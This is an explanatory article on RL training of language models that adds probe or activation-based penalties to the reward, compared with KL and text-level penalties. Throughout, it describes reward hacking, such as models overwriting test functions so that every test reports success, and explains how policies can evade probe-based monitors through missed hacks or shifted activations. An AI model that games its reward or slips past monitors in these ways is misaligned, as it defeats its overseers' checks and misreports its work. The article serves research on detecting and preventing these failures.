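# Internal model statistics in the reward: can the penalty be gamed, and how does it differ from output-level penalties?

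## What does it mean to put a model's internal statistics in the reward?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, to improve them at work that a program or a judge can grade, such as mathematics and code. The score, or *reward*, normally depends only on what the model writes. Some researchers now subtract from it a number that they compute from the network's internal state, such as the size of a vector in one layer or the output of a small classifier that looks for signs of cheating. They hope that training will then discourage cheating as well as improve the model at the task.

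### The training loop

The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In each training step, the policy samples several responses to each prompt in a batch. Each response is one *rollout*, or, when the model works over several turns, each whole episode of actions is. A grader gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm then computes the rollout's *advantage*, which is how much better it did than the group of rollouts for the same prompt, and adjusts the network's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

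Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, ran this loop for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. They graded the rollouts with fixed rules, checking the final answer in mathematics and running test cases for code. Although they showed the model no worked examples of reasoning at this stage, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

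Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of two common algorithms, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward and measures the advantage against that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the second network with the average reward of the rollouts for the same prompt.

In GRPO, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every rollout for a prompt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and learning on that prompt stalls, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. A penalty that is the same for every rollout in a group also cancels out, so an internal statistic in the reward can affect what the policy learns only if it differs between rollouts for the same prompt.

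### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, for example, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on LeetCode programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

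Both models tried rewriting the tests from the first step, but mostly failed because the tests they wrote were real checks that their solutions could not pass. After about ten steps they went back to attempting the problems, but from around step 25 they began rewriting the tests again. This time they replaced the checks with print statements that always reported success, and this behavior soon dominated training. *Steering RL Training* describes the same loophole with Qwen3-4B, which began to overwrite the test function within roughly 80 to 100 steps in every observed run and did so 79% of the time in evaluation.

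A made-up group of four rollouts, graded on Wu and Tang's scale, shows why. Rollout A solves the problem and earns 3.5. Rollout B rewrites the tests and also earns 3.5. Rollouts C and D compile but fail, and earn 0.5 each. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so A and B each get an advantage of +1, while C and D get −1. The update therefore reinforces the honest solution and the rewritten tests equally. If the problem is too hard and A fails too, B's advantage rises to 1.73, and hacking is the only behavior the update reinforces. Wu and Tang found this effect in practice. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still went back to it.

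Reward hacking can also occur outside coding tasks. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a medical chat task in which a policy can earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and a biography task in which it can add many invented facts. Policies can also exploit learned graders. Guo and colleagues saw this happen with neural reward models in large-scale training, so they did not use such models for their reasoning tasks.

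### What can be read inside the network

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token. This list is the token's *activation* at that layer, a vector that often has thousands of entries. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token. An *internal statistic* is any number computed from activations.

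The simplest statistic is a *norm*, the length of the vector. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tracks "energy loss", a measure of how the norm changes across a layer near the end of the network. Energy loss rose during RL in all three model families compared, and rose most in responses that hacked the reward. But it doesn't measure reward hacking directly, so its value as a penalty depends on how closely the two stay correlated.

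A *probe* is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and outputs a score for a particular concept, such as "this code cheats". Researchers train it on activations from labelled examples. It usually multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results.

A *difference-of-means direction* needs even less fitting. It is the average activation of texts that contain the concept minus the average activation of texts that lack it, and a new activation's score is how far it points along that direction. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences, none about programming, in which one sentence described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other did not. They computed the direction from 60 pairs and tested it on the other 20, where the shortcut sentence scored higher every time. On coding rollouts, the direction separated hacks from the rest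 with an AUC of 97%, meaning that a random hack scored higher than a random non-hack 97% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 51 to 57%.

A probe and a difference of means can give different directions for the same concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a difference of means estimates the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, provided other factors are controlled for. A probe may find a different direction if that direction separates the examples more accurately.

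### Where a penalty can act

Whatever the number, it enters the reward in the same way:

*shaped reward = task reward − λ × penalty*

Here λ is a weight the researcher chooses. Fel and colleagues derive this form from a constrained problem, in which the policy should do the task as well as possible while keeping some violation under a limit. They add that a finite λ may not hold the policy exactly to that limit.

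The penalty can come from four places.

| Where it acts | What it measures | Examples | Can the charge for a fixed text change as the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Something a program or another model finds in the words | Length; a judge model's verdict | No, if the judge stays fixed |
| The output probabilities | How likely the policy makes each token | KL penalty; entropy | Yes |
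| The policy's activations | A statistic of its own layers | Energy loss; a probe score | Yes |
| The activations of another model that reads the text | A statistic of that model's layers | A probe on a frozen copy of the policy | No, if the reader stays fixed |

Penalties on text are the most familiar. *Countdown-Code* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount whenever a check catches a hack, and Wu and Tang tried, for comparison, asking a judge model whether a rollout seemed to exploit the evaluator. The standard penalty on output probabilities is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the *reference model*, the fixed copy from before RL. An entropy term depends on how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

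The last column of the table matters more than the choice of statistic. When the penalty for a given text is fixed, the policy can lower it only by writing something else. A penalty on the policy's own activations can also be lowered by changing the activations while keeping the text the same, because training changes the weights that produce both. A *frozen reader*, a fixed model that reads the policy's text and supplies the activations, removes this second option. It uses internal numbers, but it affects the policy's training in the same way as a text judge. How a penalty on activations reaches the weights depends on whether the researcher lets gradients flow through the score.

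How the penalty is subtracted also matters. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing, then subtracts λ times a probe score between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, a hack that passes the tests with a probe score of 1 still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns at most 0. Wu and Tang penalize only rollouts whose score on the internal statistic is above their group's average. Without that rule, rollouts with below-average scores would earn a bonus, and the policy could raise its reward just by lowering the score.

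Suppose a probe scores B at 1 and the others in the group of four above at 0, with λ at 3. B's shaped reward drops from 3.5 to 0.5. A's advantage becomes 1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so the update discourages rewriting the tests. But if training lowers B's score to 0 while B still rewrites the tests, the advantages return to their earlier values and the penalty has no effect.

Penalizing an internal statistic raises the question of whether a policy can lower that statistic and keep hacking. Outputs are also easier to inspect, so does an internal penalty do anything that a penalty on outputs cannot?

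### The motive

The usual argument for using a model's internal statistics is that a hack may show in the activations earlier or more clearly than in the text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) illustrates why earlier detection would help. Its method finds new hacking habits during training and penalizes them, which lets training run longer before quality falls, but it can penalize a habit only after it has appeared. The paper names traces in the model's internal representations as a direction for future work.

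Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, scored activations token by token while models wrote out their reasoning. The signal was strong early and then faded in Llama but built up towards the end in Qwen, so it is not always strongest early. The models had learned to hack from example texts, not through RL. The classifier's labels recorded which of two fine-tuned versions had produced each text, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the versions apart.

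Jiang and colleagues instead labelled behaviour in 173,561 coding episodes from Qwen3-8B. A probe on activations the model had already computed reached an AUC of 0.949 three quarters of the way through the model's last turn. A probe on activations from an extra run at the same point, in which the model was asked about its honesty, reached 0.902. These figures come from replaying finished episodes, so they do not show that the probe fires before the cheating line of code appears. The prompts also told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", which probably made shortcuts more frequent and more blatant.

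The results on completed turns give weaker support to the motive for using activations. The activation probe scored 0.987, while a simple classifier that used 22 features of the final code and tests, and no activations, scored 0.985. The probe did better where the model could not edit the tests (0.997 against 0.973) and slightly worse where it could. Combining the two kinds of evidence raised the score to 0.997. On this task most hacks are visible in the text, and activations add a modest amount. They may add more where hacks are harder to see in the text. *Breaking Bad* (2026) cites work in which activation probes caught hacks that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed. The probe is also more practical, since it needs about 3 milliseconds and no extra tokens, while the extra pass takes about 30 milliseconds.

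Some rules apply to how a model computes its output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants. A judge who reads the output can see that a résumé mentions gender, but cannot see whether the score depended on it. This argument for looking inside the model is weaker for reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the output.

### The worry

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. A probe in the reward fits that description closely, because training then optimizes against the instrument that researchers use to monitor the model. Fel and colleagues trace this concern to Goodhart's 1975 work.

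A policy can learn to evade a probe without intending to. Researchers usually fit the probe before training, on texts that some model already produces, and measure its accuracy on those texts. RL then samples thousands of new rollouts and reinforces the ones with a high shaped reward. Hacks that the probe misses keep their full reward, so they become more common. The policy ends up exploring the probe's errors, even if they were rare at the start. For this reason, Fel and colleagues prefer the word *circumvention* to *obfuscation*, which suggests an intent to hide.

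Text penalties have this problem too. Jiang and colleagues tried a penalty based on a classifier that judged code by the words in it. By step 240, the classifier's AUC on the policy's own passing rollouts had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, which means it now tended to rate honest code as more suspicious than cheating. The policy had largely stopped writing comments, the classifier scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5, and cheating was back to 46% of the passing rollouts in training.

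With a penalty on the policy's own activations, the policy might also keep the hack and change only the activations that come with it. That failure would be harder to notice and do more damage, because developers may later rely on the same probe to catch misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, faced the same choice with a model's written reasoning. A second model reading that reasoning could spot hacks well enough that using its verdict in training was an obvious next step. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that developers should never train on any signal they depend on for detection.

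## How does a penalty on activations change the model's weights?

To lower a penalty, training moves the network's weights against the penalty's *gradient*, which lists how fast the penalty rises as each weight increases. When the penalty is computed from the policy's own activations, this gradient has two terms. One changes which rollouts the policy produces, and the other changes the penalty on a rollout whose text stays the same.

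### Two ways to lower a penalty

Suppose a policy responds to a prompt with either a hack, with probability 0.3, or an honest answer, with probability 0.7. A probe on the policy's activations scores the hack at 0.9 and the honest answer at 0.1, so the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Training can lower this by making the hack rarer. If the hack's probability falls to 0.2, the expected penalty falls to 0.26. But training can also change the activations that accompany the hack so that the probe scores it lower. If the hack's score falls to 0.6, the expected penalty falls to 0.25, even though the policy still hacks with probability 0.3.

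The general case works the same way, with a sum over every possible rollout. Write π(τ) for the probability that the policy produces rollout τ, and c(τ) for that rollout's penalty:

*expected penalty = Σ π(τ) × c(τ)*

Both factors depend on the weights. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the product rule from calculus gives:

*∇ expected penalty = Σ c(τ) × ∇π(τ) + Σ π(τ) × ∇c(τ)*

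Nobody can list every possible rollout, so an algorithm has to estimate these sums from samples. The right-hand sum is already an average over rollouts that the policy would produce. The left-hand sum becomes one through the identity ∇π(τ) = π(τ) × ∇log π(τ):

*∇ expected penalty = average of [c(τ) × ∇log π(τ)] + average of [∇c(τ)]*

Fel and colleagues give a more detailed form of this result. Their penalty is a sum over tokens. Each token's term is a function of the probe's score at that token, and a discount factor can shrink the terms for later tokens. Researchers can use the average or maximum instead of the sum, and Fel and colleagues note that this choice affects how easily the policy can evade the probe.

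The left-hand average is the *sampling term*. Moving the weights along ∇log π(τ) makes a rollout more likely, so training moves them in the opposite direction, in proportion to the penalty. The penalty is only a multiplier, so the update would be the same if the same number came from a program or a human grader. This is the ordinary reinforcement learning update. GRPO uses the advantage as the multiplier, because subtracting the group's mean makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. The update changes every layer, because every layer affects the probabilities.

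The right-hand average is the *score term*, which acts directly on the activations. A linear probe with weights v gives an activation a the score v·a + b, where b is a constant. To lower that score, the activation has to move against v. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer, finds the weight changes that would move it that way. When the text is fixed, only the layers up to the one the probe reads can affect that activation, so the score term changes only their weights. The formula for the score term includes neither the task reward nor whether the rollout was a hack.

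### Attached, detached and frozen

An attached penalty keeps both terms in the update. With a detached penalty, the training code treats the score as a constant, so the update omits the score term even though the score still depends on the weights being trained. With a frozen reader, the score term is zero because the reader's weights are not the ones being trained, so the score of a fixed text has no gradient with respect to the policy's weights.

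| Penalty | Sampling term | Score term | Can the score of a fixed text change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached, on the policy's own activations | Present | Present | Yes, and the update pushes it down |
| Detached, on the policy's own activations | Present | Dropped | Yes, as a side effect of other changes |
| Frozen reader | Present | Zero | No |

For a single update, a detached penalty is identical to a penalty from a frozen copy of the current policy. But as Fel and colleagues write, "detachment does not freeze the reader", so at the next step the detached penalty uses the updated network's activations, as if someone had replaced the frozen copy with a new one.

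Goodfire, the interpretability company where Fel and colleagues work, used a frozen reader to train a model to correct its own false claims. One probe locates claims in the model's output that may be false, and another identifies which of them are. The policy then proposes several corrections or retractions for each flagged claim, and two more probes score the proposals to produce the reward. These reward probes run on a frozen copy of the model, but the reader can also be a different model. In one experiment, Fel and colleagues scored the rollouts of a 9-billion-parameter policy with a probe on a 35-billion-parameter model.

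They also tested the effect of the score term alone while training two models not to give harmful answers. They first used a penalty computed from a frozen copy, so it could affect the policy only through its token probabilities. They then added a penalty whose gradients pass through the policy's own activations. With this second penalty, the original probe became less accurate in both models, though they ran each setting only once.

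### One group of five rollouts

The sampling term has a weakness that none of these designs removes. The group below illustrates it with a penalty weight λ of 1. For simplicity, the advantage here is the shaped reward minus the group's mean of 0.34, not divided by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Task reward | Probe score | Shaped reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
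| Detected hack | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.24 |
| Missed hack | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.44 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.44 |

The update reinforces the missed hack exactly as strongly as the honest solution. No activation has to change for this to happen, because the probe gives this text the wrong score from the start. This is semantic evasion, and a frozen reader with the same error would miss the hack too. Raising λ doesn't help, since the two rollouts have the same score and get the same penalty at any λ.

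The penalty even makes the update reinforce the missed hack more strongly. Without the penalty, all three successful rollouts would have an advantage of 0.4. The penalty lowers the detected hack's reward and therefore the group's mean, which raises the advantage of both the missed hack and the honest solution to 0.56. The update also discourages the two failures more than the detected hack, and raising λ would not change this until λ exceeded 1.25.

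An attached penalty adds the score term, which is the average of five score gradients. This term pushes down the probe's score on all five texts, including the honest solution. The effect matters most for the detected hack, whose advantage is 0.48 − 0.8 × its score if the other four rollouts are unchanged. Once that score falls below 0.6, the advantage turns positive and the update starts to reinforce the hack instead of discouraging it.

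### Why the same behaviour allows different activations

A policy could disguise a hack's activations without changing its text, because the text does not determine the activations. What the numbers in an activation mean depends on the weights that read them. If one layer writes its output in different coordinates and all the later weights that read it adjust to match, the network computes the same function.

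If an activation is (3, 1) and the next layer reads it with weights (2, 1), the result is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Rotating both the activation and the weights by a quarter turn gives (−1, 3) and (−1, 2), and the result is still 7. But the score from a probe that reads the activation's first entry changes from 3 to −1.

More generally, if an activation h is multiplied by an invertible matrix A (one that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo) and the next layer's weights W become WA⁻¹, that layer still computes WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this construction to show that infinitely many internal representations can produce identical outputs. It works for any invertible A if the next layer applies its weights directly to the activation.

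Current language models are transformers, and two features of that design limit the choice of A. One is the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating this vector leaves the computation exactly the same only if the token embeddings, all the layers and the output head use the same rotation.

The other feature is normalisation, which rescales the vector before a layer reads it. Many models use RMSNorm, which in effect divides the vector by its length. A matrix that stretched some directions more than others would change that length by different factors for different activations, which the next layer's fixed weights could not correct. Rotations and reflections preserve the length, so the next layer's weights can still correct for them. *QuaRot* (2024) explains this result and uses it to rotate language models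 without changing their output. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which has to be merged into the neighbouring weights before the rotation.

The older LayerNorm allows fewer rotations because it first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. This singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, and a general rotation would move that direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to avoid this restriction by rewriting the network in an equivalent form that uses RMSNorm. Separately from rotation, scaling lets a policy change a penalised norm without changing its outputs.

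An attention layer's weights can change in more ways without changing the layer's output. Each attention head computes value vectors from the residual stream and passes a weighted mixture of them through an output matrix. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) shows that any invertible matrix can be inserted after the value weights and undone in the output weights. A probe on the value vectors would then give a different score, but a probe on the residual stream would give the same score because the head still adds the same vector to the stream.

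These equivalences also hold in trained networks, apart from small rounding errors. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applied such changes inside the attention layers of several models. In 120 checks on two sizes of GPT-2, the most likely next token changed in only one, at a rate of about 0.05%. No predictions changed in the 93 checks on language and image classifiers.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) describes how the final-layer activations of two models with the same behaviour can differ. Suppose two models give identical output scores on every input, and each computes those scores by multiplying its final activation by a matrix. If the activations span the whole space and the matrices lose no information, exactly one invertible linear map connects the two sets of activations. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly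 agree. A probe can keep its old scores only if its weights change to match the new coordinates. The original probe's weights stay fixed, so it can fail even though another linear probe could still detect the concept. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, where two models with the same outputs may differ in more complicated ways.

Two networks with the same output probabilities have the same entropy and receive the same KL penalty. They also produce the same distribution of texts, so scoring those texts with a judge or a frozen model that reads them cannot distinguish the networks either. Only a score computed from the policy's own activations can differ between them.

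Moving the weights slightly in some directions, such as one that rotates the whole residual stream, changes activations but no output probability. Along such a direction, log π(τ) stays constant for every rollout, so the sampling term has no component there, and neither does the gradient of the task reward or of a KL penalty. The score term usually does, because moving the weights this way can lower the probe's score.

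### Does a detached penalty still push?

Researchers who debate these methods online disagree about how much protection detachment gives. Its defenders argue that a detached penalty makes some rollouts less likely, but no term in the update pushes directly for different activations on the same text. They cite the change of basis to show that the policy, meaning the rule for choosing text, is distinct from the activations that carry it out. Because a detached penalty trains the rule and affects the activations only indirectly, they expect evasion to appear mostly in what the model writes.

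Critics reply that the same weights produce both the text and the activations. Activations lead to each token, and each token becomes input for later activations, so changing the text also changes the activations. The critics add that researchers use RL where no useful gradient exists, and it still finds behaviour that scores well. On this view, removing the gradient only slows this process, so training also takes longer to discourage the hacks that the probe does catch.

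Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different failures in mind. One critic imagines an unusually good probe that misses a hack in only one of every 10,000 rollouts, and argues that RL would still find it. The scale of the DeepSeek-R1 run described earlier supports this argument, since its roughly 5.3 million rollouts would include more than 500 missed hacks at that rate. But the probe would have misjudged each of those texts from the start. The example therefore shows that detachment gives little protection against semantic evasion, which the defenders accept, but not that RL disguises the activations of a fixed text.

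In each step, RL samples many texts from one set of weights and compares their rewards. It never tries several sets of weights on the same text and keeps the one with the lowest probe score. RL can therefore reward a new piece of text directly, but a weight change that disguises a hack can arise only as a side effect of something else.

Side effects can still build up in one direction, though. Suppose the update that reinforces the missed hack in the group of five also changes how the network represents similar hacks, and the detected hack's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Its advantage then rises from −0.24 to 0.08, and the next update reinforces it too. If the side effect instead raises the missed hack's score past 0.8, with the rest of the group unchanged, that hack's advantage turns negative and training begins to discourage it. Training therefore tends to keep changes that happen to hide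 hacks and reverse changes that expose them. The gradient allows this process but doesn't guarantee that it will be strong, or that it will happen at all.

Some critics suspect that a detached penalty could do broader damage than an attached one. They argue that gradients through a particular probe would mostly break that probe, whereas RL with a detached penalty might favour ways of thinking that set off fewer probes of any kind. This is a conjecture about how training generalises, and the two-term gradient neither supports nor refutes it.

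The derivation proves less than either side concludes. It shows that a detached penalty contributes no gradient toward activation changes that leave every output probability the same. The actual weight update can still differ in direction from the gradient, because common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each weight. This rescaling can add some movement in directions where the gradient had none, though that movement isn't directed at lowering the probe's score. Most updates also change outputs and activations together, and the derivation does not establish how those updates affect the probe's score.

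Experiments can measure how training shifts a model's activations by giving the original and trained models the same text and comparing the probe's scores. Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, passed no gradient through the monitor and still found altered activations on text that the original model had written. They rewarded the policy for producing harmful text while evading the monitor, so no harmless response could earn full reward. Wong and colleagues also measured such drift under detached penalties, on a task that the policy could solve honestly. Researchers also need a run on the same task without the penalty to attribute drift to it, because ordinary RL changes activations too.

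## What do KL and other output-level penalties constrain, and what do they miss?

The usual defence against reward hacking is to penalise the model for moving away from a reference model. This is called the KL penalty because it uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers can apply it to any task because they don't have to describe the hack, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish a new hack from a new skill. A penalty on the text can target one behaviour, but someone has to specify that behaviour first.

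### The KL objective and its optimum

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise:

*average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))*

Both averages are over responses sampled from the policy, and the right-hand one is the KL divergence. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in *nats*, and the coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. A response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so the training code only has to run the reference model over each rollout and compare token probabilities.

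The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

*π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z*

The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π_opt, the objective equals β × log Z − β × KL(π, π_opt), and only the second term depends on the policy π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_opt is the best policy.

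Suppose the reference model hacks 1% of the time and a hack gets 1 more unit of reward than honest work. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of a hack by exp(2), about 7.4, and the optimal policy hacks about 7% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the optimal policy hacks 99.6% of the time. The table also covers two other values of β and a hack that is ten times rarer in the reference model.

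| β | Optimal hack rate if the reference hacks 1% of the time | Optimal hack rate if the reference hacks 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 96% |

The model changes from mostly honest to mostly hacking over a narrow range of β. Where that range lies depends on how often the reference model hacks and how much reward a hack gets. Developers rarely know either number before training, so it is hard to choose a safe β.

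The switch happens because the KL penalty for hacking is bounded. A policy that hacked every time would have a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, from the reference and would earn 0.99 more reward on average. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be 2.3, which exceeds the extra reward. At β = 0.1 it would be 0.46, less than half the extra reward.

### Distance without direction

Suppose the reference model also double-checks its work 1% of the time, and that this too raises the reward by 1. Double-checking every time would add the same 4.6 nats of KL, so any β high enough to block the hack would also block double-checking.

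*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows this trade-off on coding tasks where the policy could define its own test function that always passed. Without regularisation, hacking reached 49.8% under the system prompt used in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt tested, so the penalty also blocked most of the useful learning. The paper's alternative, a KL penalty built around personas, suppressed hacking while keeping the gains in accuracy. This suggests that the choice of what to constrain matters as much as the strength of the penalty.

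In many coding tasks, a hack receives the same reward as an honest solution, and its only advantage is that it succeeds more often. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that in this case the KL optimum keeps the ratio of hacks to honest solutions on each prompt the same as in the reference model, for any value of β. This is because the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels in the ratio.

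On a problem that the reference solves 30% of the time and hacks 1% of the time, hacks make up 1 in 31 of the responses that pass. The optimal policy keeps that share, so it never hacks more than about 3% of the time. On a problem that the reference solves only 0.1% of the time, the same 1% of hacks makes up 10 in 11 passing responses, and the optimal hack rate approaches 91% as β falls. This fits Wu and Tang's observation that hacking became dominant on the problems their models could not solve. All prompts share one set of weights, though, so what the policy learns on a problem it can only hack may carry over to one it could have solved, or the reverse. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that sharing across prompts can both suppress and amplify hacking.

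### How the theory developed

The first careful measurements came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

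The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues modeled the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For RL, the gold score followed d × (a − b × log d), where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed d × (a − b × d), which peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. They chose the second formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The gold score began to fall later when the proxy was larger or had more training data.

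Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, but at the same distance the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, as stopping training sooner would. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings, but were convinced enough to turn the penalty off in all their other experiments. They also noted that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget. For example, a policy could insert a one-line cheat into otherwise ordinary code.

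In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good outcome when the reward is the true value of a response plus an error. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

For example, suppose a response's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference model, and the policy raises that probability to 1/t. Since each of these responses is worth more than t, they alone contribute at least 1 to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.04 nats when t is 100 and below 0.001 when t is 10,000. The policy can therefore make its average reward arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence, by very rarely producing a hugely overrated response. The rest of its responses are only as good as the reference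 model's. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, true value can grow without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for adversarial text that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best such text 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward and incur a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these reward models. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, so the reassuring theorem, which assumes independence, does not strictly apply.

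A bounded reward, such as passing a set of tests, rules out the catastrophe but not reward hacking. The reward in the worked example above is also bounded, and the optimal policy still hacks 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. The tail theory covers rare, enormous errors, while reward hacking in code usually involves a modest error that the policy can repeat on every problem.

### Actions, states and worst cases

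A third line of work changes what the penalty measures. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward by its correlation r with the true reward over the situations a base policy normally encounters. It defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This is narrower than the usual sense, since a policy that hacks some problems and improves on others might not count.

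They argue that the penalty should compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, instead of comparing action probabilities one state at a time. In their simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy reward prioritises cutting the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less at each step. Each dose looks close to the base policy's, but the small cuts add up and glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

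They also replace KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over what the policy does. For the policy that always takes a 1% hack, the probability ratio is 100. KL charges the logarithm of that ratio, 4.6, while χ² charges 99. The choice comes from a bound that they prove, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

*gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]*

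If the right-hand side is positive, optimising the proxy has helped. In the insulin task, scores are negative and higher is better. The base policy scored −72.6 and unregularised RL scored −599. The best result with a KL penalty on actions was −73.4, no improvement on the base policy. A χ² penalty on occupancy reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

Results for language models are less striking. When a model writes a single response, its text is the whole state, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that penalising actions is then equivalent to penalising occupancy. Any gain must therefore come from using χ² instead of KL. χ² scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a small difference given that the KL runs varied by 0.27 between random seeds. The argument for penalising occupancy is stronger for agents that run tools over many turns, where one unusual command can lead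 to a situation the reference model never encountered. But penalising occupancy also takes more computation, because the method has to train an extra network to estimate a divergence that nobody can compute exactly.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the worst of the many true rewards that could have the same correlation r with a given proxy. The objective is again the proxy reward minus a χ² term, but the weights depend on r differently. Their policies beat Laidlaw and colleagues' method on worst-case returns across five environments. The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation. A developer has to pick r without seeing the true reward, which is a similar difficulty to choosing β.

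Two other methods from 2026 constrain weight updates instead of output probabilities. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights make little difference, on the theory that reward models are more accurate there. It reports better results than a KL penalty when rewards come from human preferences, from rules in mathematics, or from a language model acting as judge. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main direction of the weight updates changes much more in runs that end in hacking than in clean runs. They therefore restrict gradients to directions taken from a clean run. Unlike a KL penalty, this constrains the direction of change, but it requires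 a clean run first, and on mathematical reasoning it delayed the exploitation of shortcuts but did not prevent it.

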